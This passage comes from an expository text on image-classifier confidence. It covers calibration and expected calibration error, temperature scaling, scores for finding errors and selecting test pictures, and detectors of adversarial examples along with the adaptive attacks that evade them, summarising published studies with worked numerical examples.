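Adding a class for meaningless pictures is a limited remedy, because there are far more kinds of them than anyone can collect. Nguyen and colleagues put the pictures they had found into such a class and retrained the digit network. It learned to recognise them, but the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with high confidence, even after many repetitions. Both networks are now very old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the difficulty of collecting enough pictures is more general.

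### What a confidence of 99% promises

Even without these problems, a classifier would still give some wrong answers high scores. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of predictions at that confidence that are correct. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 answers at 99% confidence, about 100 of them are wrong, and an alarm that flags only answers below 95% misses all of those errors.

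These errors needn't be spread evenly over the pictures. Suppose 9,800 of the 10,000 pictures show animals in their usual setting, and the classifier gets 10 of them wrong. The other 200 show animals in an unusual setting, and it gets 90 wrong. The total is still 100, so the stated 99% is correct for the whole group, but it is far too high for the 200 unusual pictures, where only 55% of the answers are right. The same classifier would be badly overconfident on pictures from a camera that often photographs animals in that setting.

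Calibration also doesn't require the score to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and always outputs 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its constant score can't rank errors, so its AUROC is 50%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) call calibration a marginal property, meaning that it constrains confidence only on average. A model that outputs 40% for every correct answer and 30% for every wrong one is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly. How well real scores rank errors must therefore be measured separately.

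### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For n answers in M bins, where B_m is the set of answers in bin m,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

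Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers that fall into three bins.

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 1.8 |
| 300 | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 1.8 |
| 100 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 4.1%. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so the third bin adds to the total even though the classifier is underconfident there.

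But opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and the highest runs from 93.3% to 100%. If half the answers in that bin have a confidence of 94% and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 99% and are right 94% of the time, confidence and accuracy both average 96.5% and the bin's gap is zero. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that ECE tends to underestimate miscalibration because of such binning effects. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to small test sets. Small differences in ECE between two studies are therefore weak evidence that one classifier is better calibrated than the other.

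### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed correcting the scores after training by dividing all logits by a single temperature T. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled pictures held out from training. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the margins between logits shrink.

Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence but can't correct its wrong answers, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order and so leaves every label the same.

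For the two-class network with a margin of 4 on every picture, the best temperature is about 1.36. It lowers the margin to 2.94 and the confidence from 98.2% to 95%, and the ECE falls from 3.2% to zero. An operator now knows the true error rate but still can't tell which answers are wrong, because every picture gets the same 95% score.

In 2017 tests on real networks, the single-factor correction reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. More flexible corrections did no better on most image datasets. One that fitted a matrix overfitted the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Another allowed a separate factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration was therefore in the overall scale of the logits, as we would expect if training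 had simply kept raising them.

### Newer models on familiar pictures

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident on familiar pictures. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older network designs with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the pictures and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of only 3.8%. The newer designs broke the trend reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which had found accuracy and calibration improving together.

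Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the transformer's to 2.1%. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they mention extensive pretraining, design changes and training methods that discourage certainty, such as stronger regularisation. Such training methods would directly counteract the growth in margins.

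When vision-language models classify images without further training, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy varies a lot by subject. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of this gap, of 4.43% over ten datasets, with an average accuracy of 74.3%. The error ranges from 1.60% on a dataset of everyday objects to 9.12% on satellite images of land use.

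### Newer models on shifted pictures

A network that is well calibrated on familiar pictures may not stay well calibrated when the pictures change. Hekler and colleagues tested the same networks on ImageNet pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. The older networks' ECE rose with severity, as in earlier research. The newer networks' ECE fell, although their accuracy fell too. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which brings the two closer together in an underconfident network, so the lower ECE is partly the result of two errors offsetting each other.

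Recalibration can remove this protection, because a temperature that corrects underconfidence on clear pictures makes the network too confident on foggy ones. When the researchers fitted the temperature on ordinary ImageNet pictures and applied it to corrupted ones, EVA's ECE was 1.8 percentage points higher at severity level four and 3.4 points higher at level five than without recalibration.

The advantage of newer designs also depends on what the images show. After Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks on photographs of skin lesions, corrupting the images raised the ECE of every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly on huge numbers of similar pictures, rather than from the designs themselves. Sketches are also a severe test for networks trained on photographs. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026)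 reports an ECE above 55% on sketches of ImageNet classes before any correction.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks that involved realistic changes in the pictures, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Models that started from a large pretrained network, such as DINOv2, CLIP or SigLIP, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted pictures. A comparison of different model sizes indicated that pretraining, not size, was responsible.

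They also found an easy way to improve calibration on shifted pictures. When they chose the temperature, they added photographs of textures to the held-out pictures, about one for every ten already there. The textures had nothing to do with any of the tasks, but calibration improved even on shifted medical scans. On several tasks, calibration on familiar pictures got worse. This trade-off makes sense if the textures mainly lower confidence overall, because one temperature applies to every picture and can't be right for both familiar and shifted ones.

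Pretraining didn't prevent severe overconfidence on satellite pictures. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 networks, including versions of DINOv3, by training only a final layer on top of each. On two collections of ordinary colour pictures, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 2%, whether the networks had been pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures or on everyday photographs. Simulated cloud at the third level of severity raised it to 44% for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and 25% for the others. Temperature scaling couldn't correct this. A different kind of final layer, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

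Thick cloud can hide so much of the ground that nobody could name the correct class, so low accuracy is expected. A useful confidence score would fall as accuracy falls. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy dropped to 15%, but a rule that accepted only confident answers still accepted nearly every answer.

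## Which ordinary mistakes do scores expose?

Classifiers usually give wrong answers lower scores than right ones on pictures like those in their training set, even if both scores are too high to read as the probability of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this in 2016 on three networks that are now old.

| Dataset | Error rate | Average top softmax on wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
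| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so most flagged answers can be right even when it is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also measured the share of flagged answers that were wrong, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of the errors. On CIFAR-10 this average was 43%, compared with 5% for flagging at random.

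### Accepting fewer answers

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes selective classification, in which a classifier withholds every answer that scores below the alarm's threshold. Coverage is the share of pictures that still get an answer.

The table compares three thresholds for a classifier that gets 500 of 10,000 pictures wrong. At the middle threshold, the alarm flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the right answers, a total of 1,350 pictures. The other 8,650 answers are accepted, and 100 of them are wrong.

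| Threshold | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Low | 275 | 285 | 94.4% | 2.4% |
| Middle | 400 | 950 | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| High | 475 | 3,325 | 62.0% | 0.4% |

If a person checks every flagged picture, the low threshold requires about two checks per error found. The middle threshold requires 790 more checks and finds 125 more errors, or about six checks per additional error. The high threshold requires another 2,450 checks and finds another 75 errors, or about 33 checks per additional error. The remaining 25 errors have scores as high as those of most correct answers.

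The result also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier gets 2,000 pictures wrong and the alarm still catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the right answers, 400 of the 7,600 accepted answers are wrong, or 5.3%. That is slightly higher than the better classifier's error rate without any alarm, even though the alarm separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends comparing scores by AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose five answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting one answer, then two, and so on gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%, which average 19.7%. A perfect score would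 rank both errors last, giving an AURC of 13%. The AURC couldn't be zero here, because the classifier makes two mistakes however well the score ranks them.

### Choosing which pictures to check

Developers use the same scores before release. They often have many unlabelled pictures but can pay people to label only a few, so they pick the pictures that the classifier has most likely got wrong. The simplest method picks those with the lowest top softmax value. DeepGini, a popular alternative from software testing, picks those with the highest value of

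$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

Gini impurity is the probability that two labels drawn at random according to the softmax values would differ. It is 0.273 for a cat picture with softmax values of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and zero if one class has all the probability.

With two classes, top softmax, entropy and DeepGini always rank inputs in the same order, because each depends only on the larger softmax value. With more classes the rankings can differ, but usually not by much. On a ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the rank correlation between top softmax and entropy rounded to 1.000.

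*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines when such selection fails. It tests eight methods and random choice on five datasets, with two networks per dataset. Each method could pick up to 10% of the test pictures to label. The study then divides the number of errors each method found by the most it could have found with that many labels.

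On the original pictures, top softmax found 70% on average, DeepGini 69% and random choice 14%. These two simple scores were the only methods in the top three on all ten networks. But they still missed many ordinary errors. One CIFAR-10 network got 861 of 10,000 pictures wrong, and DeepGini found about 465 of these errors with 1,000 labels. The other 396 or so were outside the least certain tenth of the pictures.

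Hu and colleagues then added pictures that the networks mislabelled with high confidence, as many as each method could pick. They made these by changing the contrast or brightness of ordinary pictures, blurring them or adding noise. A search program kept and recombined promising versions until the network gave a wrong label with more than 95% confidence, or 50% on CIFAR-100. Top softmax and DeepGini found almost none of these pictures on any network, while random choice found 9%.

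This result follows almost directly from the design, since a method that picks the least confident answers will pick confident errors last. We can't infer from it how often such errors occur without a search program. Looking inside the network didn't reliably help either. TestRank, which also uses the distances between pictures, found 87% of the confident errors on one network for house numbers but no more than 20% on any other.

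Hu and colleagues report that confident errors reduced the methods' results by 39.8% on average. That figure is unreliable because the paper gives inconsistent starting values for two methods. The results for top softmax and DeepGini are consistent, and both fell to 45%.

The scores missed the added confident errors, which explains this drop, but they still found about as many ordinary errors as before. One MNIST network made 193 errors on the original digits, and DeepGini found 92% of them, or about 178. The researchers then added 1,000 confident errors, which raised the most that anyone could find with 1,000 labels from 193 to 1,000. DeepGini's result fell to 18% of that maximum, or about 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, where the networks already made more errors than the methods could pick, DeepGini's result didn't change.

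Pictures that the network labelled correctly but with great uncertainty lowered the methods' results much more. Hu and colleagues altered pictures until the two largest softmax values were nearly equal, without changing the network's label. When they added these to the test sets, the result fell from 70% to 9% for top softmax and from 69% to 14% for DeepGini. The number of errors had not changed, so the methods found fewer of them and used most of their labels on pictures the network had classified correctly. The result for ATS, which spreads its choices over different patterns of the top three classes, fell less, from 67% to 39%.

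Developers also retrain networks on the pictures they select. Retraining on DeepGini's choices raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the original data. The average gain was 2.3 points when the confident errors were added to that data, and only 0.3 points when the uncertain right answers were added.

### Finding more errors than the confidence predicts

A developer who wants to find confident errors needs information that the confidence doesn't already contain. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, get it by measuring how easily the label changes. They run an attack that needs only labels on each picture and record the average change per pixel. They then subtract the change that pictures with the same confidence usually need:

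$$\text{adversarial distance}(x) = \text{MAE}(x, x') - F(\hat{p}_x)$$

Here x′ is the altered picture, MAE is the mean absolute difference between the two pictures, and F is a smooth curve fitted to the changes and confidences of all the pictures. A negative distance means the label changed more easily than expected from the confidence. People then label the pictures with the lowest distances first.

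In a two-class classifier that uses a single weighted sum, the smallest change that reverses the label depends only on the log-odds, so two equally confident answers would need equally large changes. Measuring that change would add no information beyond the confidence. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, so one confident answer can be much easier to reverse than another. Bennette and colleagues expected easily reversed answers to rely on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, and therefore to be wrong more often.

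We expect some errors at any confidence below 100%, so finding errors isn't alone evidence that the search works. Bennette and colleagues divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidences. If people check 20 pictures that the classifier labeled with 95% confidence each, we would expect one error. If they find four, the ratio is 4.

They planted a different weakness in each of three two-class networks:

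- For cats and dogs, they removed all black cats from the training pictures.
- For male and female faces, they trained the network on colour pictures and tested it on greyscale ones.
- For shoes and other footwear, they trained the network for 75 passes through the data, although 25 were enough.

They corrected all three networks' confidence with temperature scaling on ordinary held-out pictures. They then searched 1,000 random samples of 2,000 pictures from each test set, considering only predictions of one chosen class made with more than 65% confidence.

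Adversarial distance had the highest ratio of errors found to errors expected on all three datasets. On cats and dogs, it found about four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 pictures and more than twice as many in the first 50. Random choice, a search for low confidence and two earlier search methods all stayed close to 1, but they reached nearly 2 on the greyscale faces because the network had become generally overconfident there.

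The first errors the search found in the cat and dog images were mostly dogs with light fur or light backgrounds. The network had learned to associate light colours with cats, so the search exposed a shortcut as well as individual mistakes. Averaged over the whole dataset, the network's confidence was close to its accuracy, which hid its overconfidence on these dogs.

Searching for low confidence still found more errors in total than searching by adversarial distance. Pictures chosen by adversarial distance had about the same confidence as randomly chosen ones, but the networks misclassified more of them. The method therefore suits a developer looking for an unknown weakness better than one trying to remove as many errors as possible. It is also slow, since every picture needs its own attack, and its advantage shrank as people checked more pictures. The networks had only eight convolutional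 layers and three others, so the rates are weak evidence about current classifiers.

### Looking inside the network

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* points out that top softmax uses only the logits, one per class, although the network computes them from the previous layer's features, a much longer list of numbers. Two pictures can have the same logits but very different features, as Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated with a reversible network. Some recent scores use the features directly.

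*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, a method that checks whether a network's layers support the same class as its final answer. For each layer, MACS shortens the list of numbers that enters it, sorts the training pictures into clusters, and counts how many pictures of each class are in each cluster. If a cluster contains 30 cats and 10 dogs, the layer gives a new picture in that cluster 75% for "cat" and 25% for "dog". In practice, a picture can belong partly to several clusters, and MACS averages over them.

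The percentages from all the layers form a table with one column per layer. The method compares this table with the typical table for the predicted class, which it builds from training pictures that the network labelled correctly and confidently. A closer match gives a higher score. A picture that looks like a dog in most layers but gets the label "cat" should score low, even if the last layer is very confident.

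Capelli and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-100 with VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. For each score they chose a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers on ordinary pictures.

| | VGG16, top softmax | VGG16, MACS | ViT-B/16, top softmax | ViT-B/16, MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary errors | 87% | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| Ordinary errors accepted | 65% | 63% | 57% | 55% |
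| Places365 scenes accepted | 50% | 44% | 49% | 40% |
| Most heavily corrupted pictures accepted | 68% | 54% | 65% | 57% |

On ordinary errors, top softmax ranked the answers better overall, but MACS accepted slightly fewer errors at this threshold. VGG16 gets 2,300 of every 10,000 pictures wrong. Top softmax would accept 1,495 of these errors and MACS 1,449, so 17.0% of accepted answers would be wrong with top softmax and 16.5% with MACS. But MACS adds almost three times the network's own running time on VGG16 and about the same again on the transformer.

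MACS is more useful on pictures that differ from the training data. It accepts fewer Places365 scenes, which is a clear benefit because a network trained on CIFAR-100 has few suitable labels for them. The results on corrupted pictures are harder to interpret, because the test counts every accepted picture as a failure even if the network labelled it correctly. The largest gains were on certain attacks that produce confident errors, although the attackers in these tests did not try to avoid MACS.

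*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DuFP, a method that uses only the features in the last layer before the logits. DuFP compares a new picture's features with those of the training pictures in each class. The shorter the distance to a nearby training picture of a class, the higher DuFP estimates that class's density to be around the new picture.

Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. Atypicality is one divided by the density of the predicted class. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and for one picture the predicted class has a density of 8 and its rival a density of 2. The ambiguity is 0.25. If the densities for another picture are 0.008 and 0.002, the ambiguity is still 0.25, but the picture is a thousand times more atypical because neither class has many training pictures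 nearby. Ambiguity doesn't reflect this difference, just as softmax doesn't reflect the overall level of the logits.

DuFP takes the logarithm of both measures, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, usually with a weight of 80% for ambiguity and 20% for atypicality. To compare it with 22 other methods, Li and colleagues ranked the pictures in each test set from most to least suspicious and measured how early the errors appeared. If N pictures contain M errors at positions r₁ to r_M, the measure, called APFD (average percentage of fault detection), is

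$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

If ten pictures contain two errors, at positions 1 and 4, the APFD is 80%. The best possible value is 90%, reached when the errors are at positions 1 and 2. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for each network, calculated from its accuracy.

| Unaltered pictures | Top softmax | Entropy | DuFP | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
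| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 90.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9% | 86.2% | 87.4% | 94.4% |

DuFP did better than both simple scores on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 86%, compared with about 84% for top softmax. On ImageNet-100, the only one of these datasets with large pictures and many classes, ranking by the gap between the two largest softmax values reached 87.0%, only 0.4 points below DuFP. Li and colleagues had also reduced the weight of atypicality to 1% on this dataset, because its training set has few pictures per class relative to the number of features.

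DuFP improved on top softmax by an average of 5.8% across 18 tests, but these included text and pictures altered by attacks. On the four sets of unaltered pictures, the average improvement was about 2.4%. DuFP took 11 to 35 seconds on the three sets of small pictures and almost five minutes on ImageNet-100, while top softmax took less than a tenth of a second. DuFP spent most of that time processing the training pictures, which it needs to do only once.

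### Do elaborate scores beat the simple one?

Authors usually report that their new score beats the highest softmax probability, but Jaeger and colleagues argue that the usual tests are often unfair or irrelevant. Some methods also change the classifier, so each method has to find a different set of errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors and the score detects them with an AUROC of 85%. A change in training then adds 100 obvious errors that almost always score low (AUROC 99%). The combined AUROC rises to about 92%, even though the classifier now makes twice as many errors. AURC would show the loss of accuracy.

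Other tests rate a score by how well it detects unusual pictures rather than wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is shown an ape of a breed that was not in its training set. If the classifier correctly answers "ape", rejecting the picture doesn't help the user, but a test for unusual pictures would still count the rejection as a success. It would also count it as a success if the score accepted an ordinary picture that the classifier had labelled wrongly.

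Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. The scores included entropy, averages over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, and extra outputs trained to predict whether the answer is right. The test images included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, 15 kinds of corrupted images, and images of classes missing from the training data. The top softmax score performed best overall.

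Later work mostly agrees. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) says that top softmax remains the best score across many datasets and network designs, but it cites a 2023 study for this, so it isn't new evidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews several careful evaluations and concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones. It also cites a comparison on medical images under changed conditions in which no single score was consistently best.

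The results of Li and colleagues are stronger evidence, because these researchers had no obvious reason to favour the simple scores. The recent specialised methods other than DuFP had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7, compared with 5.8 to 8.3 for scores based on softmax values. DuFP had an average rank of 1.2, so a more elaborate score can outperform the simple ones. However, its developers ran the comparison, and its lead on unaltered pictures was small.

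*ShiftGuard* got the opposite result from a similar idea. Adding a feature-distance measure to top softmax and entropy made the combined score worse at finding errors. The distance contained some information about errors, but less than confidence did. The two studies differ in how they measure distance and how much weight they give it. Li and colleagues also found that atypicality worked best as a small addition to ambiguity.

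The mistakes in *ShiftGuard* suggest why distance helps so little on ordinary pictures. Most often, the classifier labelled dogs as "cat" (67 times) or cats as "dog" (66 times). A cat that resembles a dog can still be close to many training pictures, so its distance is not unusual. But its logits for "cat" and "dog" are likely to be close together, which lowers the top softmax value. If a network has learned to use colour as a shortcut, as in the experiment by Bennette and colleagues, a cat of the wrong colour can get a much higher logit for "dog" than for "cat", and the softmax score may not reveal the error.

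## Do scores reveal an attack made by someone who knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can alter an image again to evade it, whereas a naturally unusual image, such as a photo of an oddly coloured dog, stays the same whichever detector is used. How well a score detects attacks therefore depends on what the attacker knew. In many published tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and simple detectors often do well under those conditions.

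### What an attack leaves behind in the logits

An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to keep the logits looking normal. An attack that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label can stop as soon as the wrong class has the highest logit, which leaves the top two logits nearly equal. An attack that runs for a fixed number of steps can keep raising the wrong class's logit long after the label has changed and softmax has saturated.

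To catch such excessive logits, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set an upper limit for each class. They take the top logits of the training pictures that the network labelled correctly as that class. Q₁ is the value that three quarters of these logits exceed, and Q₃ is the value that one quarter exceed. The limit is

$$T = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

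If Q₁ is 12, Q₃ is 16 and k is 3, the limit is 28, and the alarm flags any picture with a larger logit for that class.

With k set to 3, the alarm flagged no ordinary pictures on MNIST and at most 0.07% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers also report that the method covers 26% of the "adversarial space" on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. These figures give the share of the range between zero and the highest adversarial logit that lies above the limit, so they aren't detection rates. If the limit is 50 and one extreme example reaches 200, the share is 75%, even if every other attack stops at 20 and goes undetected.

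Attacked pictures can also have unusually low logits. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019), the largest logit averaged 16.5 on ordinary MNIST digits but only 10.8, 8.8 and 3.4 under three attacks. An upper limit on the largest logit would miss most of these attacked pictures. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that lowering the other classes' logits may be easier than raising the wrong class's logit.

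Their own detector is a small network that takes all the logits as input and learns to output 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. They trained it on 5,000 ordinary pictures and 700 pictures from each of eight other groups, three of which were produced by attacks. The table gives its AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary between two labels.

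| Pictures to detect | Top softmax | Network that reads the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 14.4% | 97.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| DeepFool | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary errors | 67.6% | 69.8% |

The 14.4% is far below the 50% a random score would get, because the classifier was usually more confident on the attacked pictures than on ordinary ones. An alarm that flagged high confidence instead of low would reach 85.6% on this attack, but only 5% on DeepFool.

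A single threshold has the same problem when several attacks occur together. Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) compared two detectors in *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*. The first applies a threshold to the gap between the two highest class scores. The second is a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary, trained on all ten class scores. Half of the pictures in their CIFAR-10 tests were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the share of pictures each detector sorted correctly for a ResNet-18.

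| Attack | Threshold on the gap | Classifier trained on all ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| Both together | 70.5% | 88.3% |

The threshold probably fails on the mixture because one attack leaves unusually small gaps and the other unusually large ones. A curved boundary can enclose the ordinary pictures on several sides. The trained detector's accuracy ranged from 72.6% to 98.7% across three networks and four attacks. It was lowest on the fast gradient sign method, perhaps because the classifiers still labelled about 40% of those altered pictures correctly.

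Both trained detectors learned from the same kinds of attack that the researchers later used to test them. The results therefore don't show how well the detectors would do against a new kind of attack, even one whose author didn't know about them.

### Comparing the outputs for two versions of a picture

A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but flipping moves each of an attacker's tiny changes to a different place. The changes then probably no longer line up with the network's weights. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, run the classifier on a picture and on its mirror image and measure how much the softmax values differ. If p and q are the two lists of softmax values, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

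$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a picture has softmax values of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If flipping the picture changes them to 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, D is 0.002. If flipping changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, D is 0.97, and the alarm flags the picture. The method needs no adversarial examples for training and works with any classifier whose outputs the operator can see.

Against attackers who didn't know about it, the detector was nearly perfect on ImageNet when the attack aimed at a particular wrong label, and its AUROC was 96.6% when the attack accepted any wrong label. Raising Carlini and Wagner's κ from 0 to 8, which requires the wrong label to win by a larger margin, made the top softmax score much less useful without visibly changing the pictures, but it hardly affected the detector's comparison of mirror images.

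On ordinary ImageNet errors, the same measure had an AUROC of 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for top softmax. Flipping seems to detect tampering much better than it detects other causes of a wrong label.

Covering part of the picture can work in a similar way. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small mask across a CIFAR-10 picture and average the softmax entropy over all mask positions. Adversarial examples had higher average entropy than the originals. A detector based on this average was more than 62% accurate in most tests and 96.5% accurate in the best one, so its accuracy depends heavily on the attack and the classifier.

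### Detection by density score

A detector can also ask whether the picture itself is typical, without using the classifier's output. The density score is the gradient of the log-probability density of images:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \ln p(x)$$

The density score gives the direction in which a small change would make the picture more typical fastest, and its length gives the rate. For a single measurement x that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the score is −x/σ². Suppose the brightness of natural pictures has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the strength of a fine pattern of pixels has a standard deviation of 0.01. Shifting the brightness by 0.03 from the mean gives a density score of −0.12, while the same shift in the pattern gives −300. A change too small to see can therefore produce a very large density score.

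Nobody knows the true density of natural pictures, so the detector needs a separate model to estimate the gradient of that density. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps, can do this. The expected perturbation score, a method that *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) cites, averages the density score over several amounts of added noise. In the example, adding noise with standard deviation s changes the formula to −x/(σ² + s²). When s is 0.1, the fine pattern's density score shrinks to about −3, which is still 26 times the score for brightness.

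Unlike a confidence score, a density score depends only on the picture, so it can stay normal when the classifier's answer is wrong. For example, an unaltered photograph of a cow on sand may be typical of photographs even though the faulty rule labels it "camel". Conversely, a picture with heavy camera noise can have a large density score and the right label. The density score is also no secret from an informed attacker, who can study the network that estimates it.

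### When the attacker also targets the detector

In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. The detector adds a condition, but the attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values to meet it. If the detector checked one weighted sum of a picture's 150,528 values, the attacker could keep that sum at its ordinary level and still vary the picture in 150,527 other directions.

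In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a classifier. They found that the detector also recognized attacks similar to, or weaker than, the one it was trained on. They then presented an attack that fooled both the classifier and the detector, and a way to train the detector to counter it.

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When the attacker did know, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten, and they also succeeded without access to the network's internals. According to Bahat and colleagues, detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. The best method ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Getting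 past it required somewhat visible changes to MNIST images, but the changes required for CIFAR-10 images were too small to see.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. An attack leaves a trace because the attacker had no reason to avoid it, so once a detector looks for that trace, later attackers have a reason to avoid leaving it.

Bahat and colleagues set the mirror-image detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of correctly labelled pictures. Only 2% of attacks got past it when the attacker knew just the classifier, but 100% did when the attacker also knew the detector. With the second kind of attack, the typical change per pixel rose from 0.75 to 1.64 levels out of 255, which was still too small to see.

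They then computed the softmax values at a temperature of 0.12, which makes the comparison depend mainly on the few highest-scoring classes. For an attacker who wanted one particular wrong label, this cut the success rate to 53% and raised the typical change to 7.5 levels, which people could see. An attacker satisfied with any wrong label needed changes of only about 1.4 levels.

The 53% may also overstate the protection. A low temperature saturates softmax, which can shrink the gradients almost to zero, so a gradient-based attack can fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attack with a better search method might succeed more often.

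Testing a defence with an adaptive attack is necessary, but passing the test doesn't prove that the defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences of various kinds from leading conferences. The inventors had tried to evaluate their own defences with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also recommends that researchers design each adaptive attack by hand.

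### Why a strong detector would imply a strong classifier

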